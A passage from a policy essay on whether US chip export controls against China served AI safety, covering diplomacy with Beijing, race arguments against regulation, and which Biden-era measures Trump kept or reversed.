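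A temporary lead helps with safety only if the most dangerous period comes while it lasts. Chhabra is betting that it will, because he expects transformative AI within a few years and thinks China will need longer to mass-produce advanced chips. If he is wrong about either, the United States could face the most dangerous systems after China has an independent chip industry and Washington has lost its best means of pressure.

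### Whether the controls spoiled talks with China

No country can set worldwide safety rules alone if its main rival refuses to follow them. Amodei called for keeping China behind, but acknowledged in the same essay that slowing AI globally would require China's cooperation. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt efforts to govern AI. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, quoted a Chinese technology commentator who called Amodei's position contradictory. The newspaper has an obvious interest in ending the controls, but China has less reason to help an American company slow down if the plan also requires China to stay behind.

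China has also retaliated in trade by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths. Chhabra said it used limits on gallium and germanium against American allies. These steps added to the downsides of the controls but had no direct effect on AI safety.

There is also a little evidence that talk of an AI race hurts people inside China who favor safeguards. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant said the plan's first line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard to argue for guardrails in China. This is one person's remark, passed on by a critic of the race narrative, and it concerned Trump's plan, not the chip controls.

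The controls and the talks were compatible. Biden and Xi agreed to hold the talks a month after BIS tightened the controls, and the Geneva meeting and the nuclear statement both came while the controls were in force. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that the White House deliberately kept a diplomatic channel open and explained to Beijing what it was doing and why, to limit the reaction.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) studied Biden's China policy and reached a similar conclusion about relations as a whole. Diplomacy foundered in the first two years, when Biden often described the relationship as a struggle between democracy and authoritarianism. In the second half of his term, the two governments restored high-level channels and military contacts, and China resumed cooperation on fentanyl. The study relies on interviews with 33 former Biden officials, who had reason to think well of their own diplomacy,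 though the meetings did take place.

It is harder to say whether the controls made the meetings less useful. China complained about the controls in Geneva, but its diplomats might have been just as guarded without them, since governments seldom tell a military rival how advanced their technology is.

### What the leader does with its lead

The weakest premise is that the leader will use its lead to be careful. The October 2022 controls did not require American developers to use the time they gained for safety work. Biden's 2023 order required some of them to report on their models, but not to slow down.

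Opponents of AI regulation have used China as a reason to regulate less. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws made the same argument, according to the Lawfare article. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that regulation at home has been sacrificed because of the arms race framing.

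People can use this argument against caution whether America's lead is narrow and easily lost or wide and worth protecting. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, David Sacks said it showed that the race was close and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order. By September 2026, Trump said America was ahead of everyone, in a statement quoted by Rendall and colleagues. He still rejected calls to slow down, which he described as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pass the United States.

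Both positions rest on the belief that China would not slow down if America did. Alvin Wang Graylin called this "complete BS" as a guest on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. The United States has never tried slowing down, so neither his view nor Trump's has been tested.

Supporters can fairly answthat a country can pursue both a lead and safeguards. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* that Anthropic asked the White House in March 2025 for both tighter chip controls and government tests of models for security risks. Biden had pursued the two together for most of his term. But this shows only that a leading country can be careful. The case for the lead also needs a reason to expect that it will be, and a change of president was enough to remove most of the safeguards.

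### Security language and catastrophic risk

Another defense is that officials had to talk about national security, and China in particular, to get a hearing for catastrophic risk. Samm Sacks described the incentive without endorsing it: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

Chhabra has confirmed part of this, telling ChinaTalk that the development of language models was a big part of the administration's concern when it introduced the chip controls. But he said the use of such chips to model nuclear explosions and design weapons was easiest for people to understand. That use was real, he said, though not on a scale that export controls would much affect. The design of BIS's chip threshold also suggests that the administration was concerned about language models.

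Chhabra's remark does not show that he was worried about losing control of AI. When the interviewer asked how much the possibility of radically more capable AI had influenced policy under Biden, he talked about coding and cyberattacks. Someone can expect AI to become extremely powerful and still fear mainly that China will have it.

The claim that no other language would have worked is too strong. Biden's 2023 order addressed self-replication and biological weapons, which are national security concerns whether the threat comes from China, a terrorist or a malfunctioning model. Officials could therefore use security language without making China the central problem, and they mostly did so when addressing biological weapons.

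Critics say the emphasis on China changed the concern about AI itself. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that "every background conversation" with Biden's top officials came back to China, and that every move aimed to keep China from getting ahead. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of earlier research, finds that comparisons with the Cold War stem largely from treating AI as a security matter. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* claims that effective altruist think tanks used their access to the White House to push a hawkish agenda, and that this was the movement's most serious danger.

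The public record supports a milder version of this criticism. The Biden administration kept working on misuse and loss of control until the end, but it used stronger tools to compete with China. Companies needed permission to sell an advanced chip to China, but not to release an advanced model at home. This difference may reflect the law as much as the administration's priorities, since Congress had given the government broad power over exports and no comparable power over AI models. Biden pursued superiority less single-mindedly than Open Philanthropy had feared, but he left his successor a popular argument for racing and few binding rules on safety.

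### Which measures lasted

Trump reversed parts of both programs.

| Biden-era measure | Main aim | Legal form | Under Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chipmaking equipment for China | Competition | Regulation | Still in force and somewhat tighter by September 2025 |
| Limits on AI chips for China | Competition | Regulation | Loosened from August 2025 |
| Worldwide AI diffusion rule | Competition | Regulation | Rescinded in May 2025 |
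| Company reports on large models | Catastrophic risk | Executive order | Ended in January 2025 |
| Limits on agencies' use of AI | Catastrophic risk and civil rights | Presidential memorandum and framework | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| Government tests of frontier models | Catastrophic risk | Voluntary agreements | Expanded |

The competition measures lasted somewhat better, though Trump's officials did not all agree on what competition required. The Wire China reported that even while bargaining over export controls, they required Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to get individual licenses to send equipment to their own factories in China. Liza Tobin, who had worked on China at the NSC under both Trump and Biden, thought the decision to let Nvidia sell more chips to China had given the country "the key" to its biggest constraint. The administration had also lost many of its specialists. One former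 official compared the situation to trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons with no physicists.

The cost to American companies may explain the pattern better than the aim of each measure does. Equipment makers complained about the controls but kept much of their Chinese business, and AI developers agreed to the tests. But Nvidia fought hard against limits on its chips, and its chief executive took his case directly to Trump. This is only a reasonable guess, since it rests on six measures and one change of president.

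A policy's legal form also affected how easily it could be undone. Trump could end the reporting requirement with a signature on his first day, but his administration had to act through BIS to change the export rules. It still announced the end of the diffusion rule within four months, so issuing a policy as a regulation gave it only modest protection.

The comparison cannot show that the race with China caused the loss of the risk measures. David Sacks cited DeepSeek's new model to defend Trump's decision to revoke the 2023 order, but the model came out on the day of the revocation, so it probably didn't influence the decision. No one can know whether the reporting requirement would have survived if Biden had talked less about China. But officials who hoped that linking safety to American leadership would protect the safety rules from a change of government were mistaken, because Trump kept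 the goal of leading and argued that the rules hindered it.
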